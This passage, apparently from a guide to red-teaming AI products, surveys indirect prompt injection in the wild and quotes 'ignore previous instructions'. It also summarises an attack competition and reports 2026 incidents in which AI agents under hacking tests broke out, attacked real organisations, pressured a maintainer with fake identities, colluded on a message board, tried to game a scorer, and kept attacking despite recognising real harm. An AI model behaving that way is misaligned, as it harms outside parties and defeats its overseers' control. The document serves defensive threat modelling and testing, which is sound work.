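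Some of this difference probably comes from where each team looked, since a security company's data is likely to contain more malicious websites than a general archive does. Unit 42 doesn't give its sample size, so its percentages are hard to interpret. The teams also interpreted similar instructions differently. Unit 42 rates an instruction by the harm it would do if it worked, so it gives an instruction to delete a database its highest severity rating. Google found similar commands to delete files, thought they were unlikely to work, and attributed most of what it saw to pranks and experiments by individual website authors. A red team can't tell from either interpretation how many of the website authors were criminals.

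The researchers also disagree about how organised the people writing these injections are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Templates can also spread when people copy jokes from one another, and Khodayari and colleagues saw heavy reuse without treating it as proof of coordination.

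All of these injections look crude next to published attacks, but the surveys by Google and Khodayari would have had trouble finding sophisticated ones because both began with known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their injections directly replaced the model's task, which is almost guaranteed when the search terms include phrases like "ignore previous instructions". A careful attacker could avoid those words, write in another language, put the instruction in an image, or show it only to visitors that look like AI agents. The researchers accept that their count is a minimum. The count is good evidence that crude injections are more common than crude attempts at theft, but only weak evidence that advanced attacks are rare.

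### Would a criminal attack like a contestant?

Competitions provide much more evidence about advanced attacks. Dziemian and colleagues ran one as a successor to a 2025 contest called ART, with support from several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

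Attacks succeeded against every model, least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Agents that used tools such as email or shopping services were easier to attack (4.8%) than agents that operated a computer screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). These models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

An attacker's real chance of success may be much higher than these percentages suggest. The percentages include every failed attempt, but an attacker can practise in private and send the victim only a version that has worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, at least half worked again. Suppose a criminal finds a working email after 200 private attempts. The success rate across those attempts is 0.5%, but the email sent to the victim might have about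 a 50% chance of working, provided the victim's assistant is set up like the one the criminal practised on.

Attacks developed against one model can also work on others. Forty-four attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One contestant used 63 variations of a template to tell the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together, the variations worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Criminals could share a template like this as easily as people shared DAN.

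Contestants do resemble criminals in their persistence and their willingness to reuse whatever works. But they had several advantages:

- They saw the conversation before writing the injection, and knew exactly which action the agent had to take.
- The organisers had asked for any extra filters around the models to be turned off.
- They could fail thousands of times without a victim noticing or the police taking an interest.

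For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. This seems too strong, because the rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners, and a skilled criminal could do better than the average contestant even with less information. Criminals can also try again over several turns, which the rules didn't allow.

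Contestants are a much worse guide to what criminals want, because the organisers chose the contestants' goals. The prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack, and a contestant could earn it by hiding an email of no interest to criminals. A red team can borrow the contestants' methods, such as inserting fake reasoning that the model may mistake for its own, but it needs other evidence to decide on the attacker's goals.

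### Waiting for attackers or following researchers

A red team that waited for a clearly criminal case before testing for indirect prompt injection would have started in about December 2025. By then, researchers had been publishing attacks on commercial assistants for more than a year, and EchoLeak had shown that an outsider could take data from one of the most widely sold assistants. If the team's company had launched an email assistant in the meantime, it would not have tested the product for a known way to steal from customers.

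It is less clear how much harm the delay would have caused. There is little public evidence that criminals used these methods before the end of 2025. But few victims would notice and report an attack that conceals itself, so the public record would look much the same if a moderate number of thefts had succeeded. Waiting also makes the problem harder to fix, because it is easier to restrict an assistant's permissions before customers rely on them.

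Public evidence also takes time to appear. Injections were on thousands of web pages by October 2024, but Khodayari and colleagues didn't publish their count until April 2026, so a team that relied on surveys would have learned about them 18 months late. The first claim therefore holds up well, at least for products that read untrusted content and can act on it.

Demonstrations are only partly misleading about which attacks red teams should test. Researchers concentrated on stealing data and taking over agents. On the open web, people mostly wanted to confuse crawlers or protect their content, and those with something to gain mostly wanted a favourable judgement from the model. Khodayari and colleagues found 502 injections aimed at getting positive reviews and 48 at promoting job candidates, compared with 13 aimed at stealing data. The scammer with the military glasses also wanted a favourable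 judgement.

This makes sense given the effort each attack takes. A scammer already has to submit the advertisement to the reviewer, and a job applicant already has to submit a CV, so adding a hidden sentence takes almost no extra work. To steal data from an office assistant, an attacker has to choose a victim, get an injection past the product's defences, and find a way to receive the data. A red team that read only the research could easily have tested the office assistant thoroughly and overlooked the ad checker.

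These surveys covered only web pages. Nobody can survey the world's inboxes, so criminals may have been trying to steal data by email all along. GTG-50020 later did roughly what researchers had warned about. The researchers' demonstrations helped predict the worst outcome but were much less useful for predicting the most common one.

Both kinds of evidence can go into the same test plan. A team can replay the 54 common templates automatically whenever the product changes, with little effort. Its experts can then focus on testing for data theft, and on products that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

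A red team could also have predicted the ad-review attack in 2023, before anyone found one. Scammers were trying to get past advertising reviewers long before the reviewers were language models. The team could have taken the method from Greshake's paper and the motive from the company's own fraud records, by asking who already sends text to the system and profits from its decisions.

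## When the AI agent under test becomes the attacker

A red team that asks who could profit from fooling an AI system is more likely to think of scammers, job applicants and spies than of the model it is testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations or people during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Criminals had already set agents on victims, but in these cases no person had chosen the target or wanted anyone to attack it.

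### Three tests that reached real targets

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of capture-the-flag challenges, when agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running under reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, gives the most detailed account. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. From 11 July, about 700 of them took part in the attack.

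OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which ended in break-ins at three real organisations. The models' prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests had misunderstood each other.

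In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

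AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent also planted instructions for other people's AI coding assistants, which made the model under test an attacker using indirect prompt injection.

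Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, in 43 attempts (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, in 35 attempts. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but this rate isn't comparable with AISI's because AISI gave every agent an open connection, while many of the runs Anthropic reviewed may never have had one.

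The table shows which assumptions failed in each case.

| Assumption | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker is a human outsider | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| The test environment is closed | Failed: agents got out | Failed: the connection was open from the start | Not made: AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools |
| Agents act separately | Failed: about 1,200 shared a message board | Held: each run involved a single agent | Failed: one agent left messages and accounts for others |

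The assumption about separate agents matters more than it may seem to. Suppose an attack takes $k$ steps, and each of $n$ agents has a probability $p$ of working out any given step. If the agents work separately, one of them has to manage every step alone, and the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p^k)^n.$$

If they share everything they find, each step needs only one successful agent, and the chance becomes

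$$\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)^k.$$

Suppose 1,200 agents each have a 1% chance of completing each of three steps. If they work separately, the chance that any of them completes all three is about 0.1%, but if they share their progress, they almost always succeed. Real agents are less independent than this calculation assumes and worse at sharing, and METR describes duplicated work and conflicts on the message board. But METR also found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone. A tester who measures one agent at a time could therefore badly underestimate what a thousand of them will do.

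### What the agents were after

In an early account, Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. But METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of a flaw that the benchmark's developers hadn't noticed. These agents had found a way to produce the right flags anyway, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face to look for information about this check in stored records of other ExploitGym runs. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check.

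The agents joined the attack for reasons that would be strange in a criminal: they thought it would help the group's research, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". They took part even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing.

METR was right to hedge with "seemed". Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't query the main model, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI also chose the period the investigators examined.

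Even a confirmed motive would be hard to fit into Microsoft's template. The template's entry for the actor is "a scammer", and a tester can infer a lot from that. A scammer wants money, looks for people who have some, and gives up when the fraud costs more than it earns. A tester can infer much less from "an agent taking a hacking test". The tester gave the agents their overall goal, but during the test they formed another goal, based on a mistake, that led them to Hugging Face. They didn't set out to harm Hugging Face, but the prospect of harm didn't deter them.

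An agent's stated reasons don't reliably show what it believed. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise, based on what the models usually wrote in their reasoning. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

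AISI's follow-up suggests that telling Mythos 5 its target is real may not be enough to stop it from attacking. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replicated the AISI test in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate didn't fall when the researchers stated that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Because the two sets of experiments disagree, a red team's threat model can't assume that Mythos 5 stops when it learns that the target is real.

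It can record what it can observe: the task, what the tester told the agent, what the agent did, and how often the agent did the same when the evidence changed. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to treat harmful actions as important evidence of an alignment failure (a failure to act as intended), even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### One entry, before and after

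The next table shows how a threat-model entry for a hacking test might change. It is an illustration based on the three incidents, not a document from any of the organisations.

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model under test | The model, its prompt and tools, the test network, any service it shares with other agents, and the contractor's equipment |
| Actor | A person who will use the model for hacking once it is available | The model itself, or several copies of it, with no person directing the attack |
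| Aim | Money, espionage or disruption | A passing score. The team also records whether the task has a permitted solution |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The person asks for help with an attack, and the model helps or refuses | The permitted route fails; the agent tries others, reaches a real system and attacks it; it may pass on what it learns to other agents |
| Weakness | Insufficient safety training | Insufficient safety training, combined with an open connection, no list of permitted targets, or nobody watching the test as it runs |
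| Impact | Harm to someone after release | Harm to someone outside the test while it is still running |
| Evidence | Seen in use, by human misusers | Seen in use, during tests with some safeguards off |

The threat model should keep its entry for human misusers alongside the new one for the AI agent, because people still misuse models. "Aim" is now a separate row, because "AI agent" doesn't imply a particular aim the way "scammer" does.

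The evidence is hard to grade. *Seen in use* fits because Hugging Face never agreed to be a target, but all three organisations had told the agents to hack something and had removed protections that customers' models normally have. In August, AISI knew of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Without the words "during tests with some safeguards off", the entry would suggest that any office assistant might do the same.

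A red team can test the new entry by giving an agent a task with no permitted solution and placing a simulated outside company within its reach. In Anthropic's test of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to infer from the 30% how they would behave towards a real company.

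### Warnings before July

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues had already compared adversarial software to an insider threat. By July 2026, all three organisations had more direct evidence.

OpenAI had the most specific warning. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company says the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. METR notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The earlier behaviour was much the same as in the breach and occurred at the same company, so it could reasonably have changed the threat model by June.

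AISI had warnings from its own research. In March, it announced on its blog a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of sandboxes, the isolated environments in which testers run them. In April, it described an agent that had worked out, from inside a sandbox, which organisation was running it. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

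Anthropic had described milder versions of the behaviour in the reports it publishes with its models. The January break-in was also in its records, but nobody noticed it until August.

An organisation can know that a threat is possible without giving it enough priority to change how it sets up tests, and none of the three organisations had given this one enough. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran, so the alert that exposed the incident came from general security monitoring. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

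The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were. A benchmark for breaking out of sandboxes measures an ability, and gives little reason to expect that an agent will invent people to deceive a stranger. AISI had never before seen a model aim social engineering at real people. But some of the precautions were easy. A list of permitted targets takes a few minutes to write, and it would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often in reruns with clues that it had no authorisation. The list might have done less to restrain Mythos 5.

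### Attacks, faulty tests or both

Anthropic first described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). In its September assessment, Anthropic also blamed the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for pursuing the task despite possible harm. It still held that a properly closed environment would have prevented all four incidents.

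The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* places more of the responsibility on the tests. It notes that the same contractor built all four, and calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI considers its own incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. In August, AISI acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and in October it published a further investigation into how alignment failures had contributed (AISI, 2026).

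The best evidence on this question comes from putting different models in the same situation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The shared set-up can't explain that difference, but training probably explains some of it. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat for a high score attacked in 38% of runs.

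At least in Anthropic's and AISI's incidents, both causes contributed: the model's behaviour made an attack likely, and the open connection let it reach a real victim. "Attack" is still the right word for the break-ins, because the organisations had intruders in their systems regardless of the agents' reasoning.

How general the problem is remains less clear. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that these didn't establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. By late October, according to The Indian Express, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also disclosed undesired behaviour by agents. Newer models aren't uniformly better. Anthropic's models have improved in its own simulations, but AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often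 than OpenAI's earlier models.

Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI has decided to run future evaluations without internet access. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like ordinary use, where many agents need a connection. Red teams will have to study the behaviour mostly in simulations, where a model that dismisses its victims as simulated will be correct.

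## How to revise a threat model: triggers, schedules and a worked example

AISI judged that open internet access was an acceptable risk, but this became wrong as models improved, even though nobody had changed the test. Any threat model can go out of date in this way, so a red team needs to know what causes it and when to check.

### Four reasons a threat model goes out of date

The online shop in this example is invented, as are its figures. Its customer-service agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The shop's threat model could go out of date for four reasons.

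- The product changes. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, point out that a safe model can become dangerous when a developer connects it to tools such as a payment system. If the shop lets its agent change delivery addresses, parcel thieves gain a reason to write to it.
- The model becomes more capable. If the shop switches to a larger model that can decode base64, encoded emails that used to be harmless could start to work.
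- Attackers adapt to defences. Wang and colleagues report that models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to attacks over several turns. If the shop's filter checks each email separately, a fraudster can spread a request over five emails.
- Attackers gain cheaper access. The method stays the same, but more people can afford to use it. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, claim that their company's testing agent cuts the work of building a set of attacks from weeks to hours, and a fraudster with a similar tool could send the shop thousands of complaints instead of ten.

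The shop knows in advance when it will add a tool or switch models, so it can revise its threat model before the change goes live. It gets no warning when fraudsters find a way around its filter or start using cheaper tools, so it has to check for those changes at regular intervals, both in its own records and in public ones such as ATLAS, which MITRE updates monthly. Even a quarterly check can be late, since Google's statement about autonomous attacks went out of date in ten weeks.

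### How European banks turn intelligence into tests

Financial regulators have the most developed system for basing tests on evidence about attackers. The European Central Bank (ECB) first published its framework for such tests, TIBER-EU, in 2018, according to its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made the tests compulsory for the banks and other financial firms that regulators select. DORA (available on EUR-Lex) contains the main duties, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds the details. Both are legally binding, while the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is non-binding guidance on how to carry them out.

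A test of a bank goes roughly like this:

1. An outside company, called the threat intelligence provider, studies who might attack the bank, how those attackers work and which weaknesses they could find. This typically takes about four weeks.
2. The provider proposes scenarios with different attackers and methods. Together, they have to target every critical function that the test covers.
3. The leader of a small team inside the bank chooses at least three scenarios. The choice has to take account of the provider's recommendation, the regulator's comments, the testers' opinion of what is feasible, and the bank's size and risks.
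4. The provider describes the chosen scenarios in a report, which the regulator has to approve.
5. The testers turn the report into a plan and attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The staff who defend those systems don't know that a test is under way.
6. The testers and defenders replay the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses they found.

The provider must always come from outside the bank. If it belongs to the same company as the testers, the two must have separate staff. This probably makes it harder for testers to choose the attacks they are good at. An AI red team could do something similar by asking its company's fraud department to draw up the list of attackers.

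The ECB acknowledges that the intelligence is limited, because real attackers may prepare for months and ignore the law, while the provider has a few weeks and must obey it. The bank can therefore give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can still test the later stages of the attack.

The rules also let one of the chosen scenarios, but no more than one, depart from the intelligence to cover attacks that nobody has seen yet. The ECB calls this "scenario-X" and suggests using it for methods that the provider expects attackers to adopt. A bank can also leave it out, which seems reasonable because banks have a long record of attacks to draw on. A company whose AI agent has been running for six months has a much shorter record, and should probably set a minimum number of speculative scenarios as well as a maximum.

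DORA requires these tests at least every three years, though a regulator can ask a particular firm for more or fewer. The ECB attributes the three-year norm to the cost of the tests. Three years would be far too long for most AI products. A team that tested an email assistant at the end of 2022 and tested it again at the end of 2025 would have missed everything from Greshake's paper on indirect prompt injection to EchoLeak.

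Besides the three-yearly test, DORA requires banks to run appropriate tests at least once a year on all systems that support critical functions. The ECB also expects the testers and the intelligence provider to keep updating the scenarios during the three-yearly test. An AI company could copy this combination of frequent small tests, an occasional large one and continuous updates, but with shorter intervals.

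### What the EU asks of AI developers

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers who sign up commit to creating, implementing and updating a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how they keep the risks from their models acceptable.

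This duty covers a developer's whole process for managing risk. DORA's testing rules are much more specific and even specify the number of scenarios. A developer could update either its framework or its red team's threat model without changing the other.

METR's (2025) outline of such a framework comes closer to what a red team needs. Its section on updates covers the events that trigger an assessment, what the assessment should contain, and a log of changes. The outline also calls for open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour, which has a similar purpose to the banks' scenario-X.

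Following the code is optional. Developers can also show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing against them on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The code may also need updating. A statement issued with it, on the same site, calls on the Commission to present a mechanism for revising the safety chapter.

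The chapter covers companies that develop models. The invented shop only uses one, so it has to set its own schedule.

### A first threat model for the shop

Wang and colleagues argue that a red team should start from the product's safety specification, because whether an output is harmful can depend on the product. They cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, which found that most covered only the model and not the product around it.

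The shop's specification allows the agent to refund up to $100 without human approval, but only to the card that paid for the order. The agent may discuss an order only with the customer who placed it. The red team can try to break each rule and check whether it succeeded. An attack works if money leaves the shop's account for an order that doesn't qualify, or if one customer's details reach another.

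The team then asks who would profit from breaking each rule, and looks for evidence in the shop's fraud records and in published research. It ranks the threats by expected monthly loss,

$$L_i = f_i \, p_i \, \ell_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the number of attempts per month, $p_i$ is the share that succeed, and $\ell_i$ is the loss from each success.

| Threat | Evidence | Attempts per month | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected monthly loss |
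|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived | Seen in use | 400 | 10% | $60 | $2,400 |
| A customer tells the agent to ignore its refund rules | Seen in use | 200 | 4% | $100 | $800 |
| Instructions hidden in an attachment make the agent reveal other customers' details | Shown | 4 (a guess) | 2% | $10,000 | $800 |

The shop wants to predict damage, so its formula multiplies its factors, unlike Anthropic's risk score. The most expensive threat is an ordinary lie that doesn't require tricking the model. A red team that built its threat model from jailbreak collections would have missed it.

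The 4 attempts a month in the last row is the least certain number, because the shop has no record of such attempts. The expected loss would be zero if there were none and $8,000 if there were 40, which would make this threat rank first. The team should record this range and treat the ranking as provisional. The success rates may also be too low, because a fraudster can place a few real orders and practise on the agent before trying anything expensive.

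Suppose the team has 100 hours for testing. It reserves 20 for attacks that aren't on the list, and in those hours testers may try anything that could break the specification. It divides the other 80 in proportion to expected loss, so false claims get 48 hours and the other two threats get 16 each. This split is only a starting point. A simple script can send hundreds of false claims, so the team might reasonably move some of its experts' time from false claims to hidden instructions.

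### Estimating how many attacks are still unseen

The 20 hours are a judgement, but the shop can compare them with an estimate of how often new kinds of attack will appear. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If the shop has observed $N$ attempts, and $n_1$ types of attack have appeared exactly once, then

$$P(\text{the next attempt is of an unseen type}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}.$$

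Suppose staff sort last month's 600 recorded attempts into 40 types, 18 of which appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate is 18/600, or 3%. If nothing changes, about 18 of the next 600 attempts should belong to types that aren't yet in the record.

To see why this works, pick any attempt in the record and imagine that it had arrived last. It would have been new to the shop only if no other attempt was of the same type, and that is true of 18 attempts out of 600. More formally, if each attempt has probability $p_i$ of being of type $i$, then

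$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n_1}{N}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the chance that attempt number $N$ belongs to a type missing from the first $N-1$.

This reasoning assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from the same fixed mix of types, which isn't true when attackers adapt. Suppose the shop installs a filter that blocks a method used in 200 of the 600 attempts, and the attackers behind half of those attempts switch to methods that nobody has tried on the shop before. At least 100 of the next 600 attempts (17%) will then be of new types, more than five times the estimate. The shop couldn't have predicted this from the old record, because those attackers had no reason to look for another method before the filter.

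A change to the product also makes the estimate unreliable. On the day the shop lets its agent change delivery addresses, nobody has yet tried to misuse the new tool, so the estimate is still 3%. The record couldn't include such attacks earlier because they weren't possible.

The estimate can also go wrong when the product and its defences stay the same. If somebody posts a working message on a forum and 1,000 people paste it into an email, $N$ rises to 1,600 while $n_1$ stays at 18, so the estimate falls to about 1.1% even though the other attackers are as inventive as before. The estimate also depends on how finely staff sort the attempts. If they treated every wording as a separate type, nearly all 600 attempts would be unique and the estimate would be close to 100%. With only two or three broad types, it would be zero. The record omits attacks that nobody noticed, and the estimate doesn't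 measure how much damage a new type would do.

For these reasons, the shop should treat 3% as a minimum for its reserve. It actually reserves 20%, which is between that minimum and the one-third a bank can reserve by using one of a test's three scenarios for speculation.

The estimate may be more useful as an alarm. The shop expects about 18 attempts of new types next month if nothing changes. If staff find 100, something has probably changed, and the red team should revise its threat model and look for the cause.

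### Three revisions

The shop now decides to let its agent change the delivery address of any order that hasn't shipped. Before the launch, the red team looks for people who would profit from the change. The shop's telephone staff already get about 30 calls a month from people trying to redirect somebody else's parcel, and the average parcel is worth $150. In tests, the agent agrees to 20% of such requests. If it gets as many as the telephone staff do, the expected loss is $30 \times 0.2 \times \$150 = \$900$ a month, which ranks the new threat second. The true figure could be higher, since sending emails takes less effort than phoning.

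The team also tests the new tool in combination with the old ones. For example, a customer could redirect a parcel to a friend, then claim it never arrived and ask for a refund.

Two months later, another retailer reports that criminals hid instructions in PDF receipts and got its agent to disclose customer records. The shop's red team checks whether the same attack could work on its own agent, which also reads PDFs and can look up customers. It could, so the team changes the grade for hidden instructions from *shown* to *seen in use*.

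The team can't tell from one incident at another company how often this shop should expect the attack, so it searches last month's attachments for hidden text and finds 15 attempts. It also has to find out at once whether any of them worked. Staff had missed all 15, so the Good–Turing estimate didn't include them. The count replaces the guess of 4, and the expected loss rises from $800 to $3,000. Hidden instructions are now the most expensive threat, and the team raises the time budgeted for testing them from 16 hours to 34.

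The shop responds with a defence that strips hidden text from attachments. None of the 15 messages work when the team replays them, but real attackers may adapt, so the testers spend two days reworking the attack. They find that visible instructions worded like a courier's note succeed 1% of the time. The team enters this 1% success rate in the threat model, rather than zero, and the expected loss falls to $1,500.

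Wang and colleagues recommend testing each safeguard separately as well as in the full system, because a strong safeguard can hide a weak one. The team therefore repeats the original attack with the new defence switched off to see how well the model resists by itself. A month later, it again counts the attacks attempted under each threat, in case attackers have moved to a different one.

| Threat | First version | After the new tool | After the incident | After the defence |
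|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about parcels | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Telling the agent to ignore its rules | $800 | $800 | $800 | $800 |
| Hidden instructions in attachments | $800 | $800 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Redirecting someone else's parcel | Not possible | $900 | $900 | $900 |

Each event changed only one row, so the team could revise the threat model in days without starting again from the specification. The team would need to do a fuller review if the shop switched to a different language model, because that could change every success rate in the table.

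### Retiring old entries

If a threat model only grows, testers will eventually have too little time for each entry. Suppose that attempts to make the agent ignore its refund rules fall from 200 a month to 5, and the success rate falls to 0.1%. The expected loss is now 50 cents a month, which doesn't justify any of the experts' time. The shop can take the entry off the priority list but should keep it as a regression test, an automatic test that runs after every change to check that an old fault hasn't come back.

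The old attack may have disappeared because the defence works. If the shop later replaces that defence or switches to a model with different training, the attack could start working again. A team that had kept the old messages could discover this in a few minutes by rerunning them, but one that had deleted its tests when the attempts stopped would find out only after the shop had lost money.

Keeping the tests costs very little. Running 50 old messages 30 times each, at a cent per run, would cost $15.

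Regression tests also go out of date. If developers adjust the filter until it blocks those 50 messages, the agent may pass every test and still fail when somebody changes a few words. Shen and colleagues found that slight rewording made old jailbreaks work more often. The shop could run half of its tests in the original wording to check whether an old fault has returned, and have a model reword the other half before each run to check whether the fix covers more than the original messages.

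For each retired entry, the team should record when attackers last used the method, why it left the priority list, and what would bring it back. An entry should return if the method succeeds in a regression test or a new report shows attackers using it. The team should delete an entry only when the system no longer has the feature the attack targets. For example, if the shop stops letting its agent change addresses, it no longer needs to test for redirected parcels.

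### What constant revision costs

Revising a threat model takes staff time and makes it harder to tell whether the product is getting safer. If the threat model changes between two rounds of tests, the two attack success rates estimate different things, and testing more attacks won't fix that. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical study that judges a new treatment by how many patients survive two years and the old one by how many survive three.

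The shop could easily mislead itself in this way. Suppose its first round has 1,000 attempts: 800 false claims, of which 10% succeed, and 200 hidden instructions, of which 2% succeed. The overall success rate is 8.4%. In the second round, the success rates fall to 8% and 1%. With the same mix of attempts, the overall rate would be 6.6%, a fall of about a fifth. But the team has also changed the mix to 400 false claims and 600 hidden instructions, so the overall rate is 3.8% and the risk seems to have more than halved.

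A change in the rules for testers can raise the reported success rate even if the agent hasn't changed. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 18% chance of working at least once in ten attempts ($1-0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$). If the team starts giving testers ten attempts because real fraudsters try repeatedly, the reported rate could therefore rise ninefold. The new rule is more realistic, but rates from before and after the change aren't comparable.

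The team can avoid most of this confusion by reporting a success rate for each threat as well as an overall one. Whenever it changes the mix, it can also run the old and new versions once on the same agent to see how much of the difference in the overall rate comes from the tests. Google could do the same whenever it changes its basket of attack chains. This adds a round of tests, but most of them can be automated.

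A reasonable compromise is for the shop to revise individual entries as soon as a trigger occurs, but measure progress only with a set of tests that stays fixed for a year at a time. The red team would test a new threat immediately and add it to the fixed set at the next annual review. Keeping the set fixed would also make it harder for the shop to improve its results by dropping tests that its agent keeps failing.
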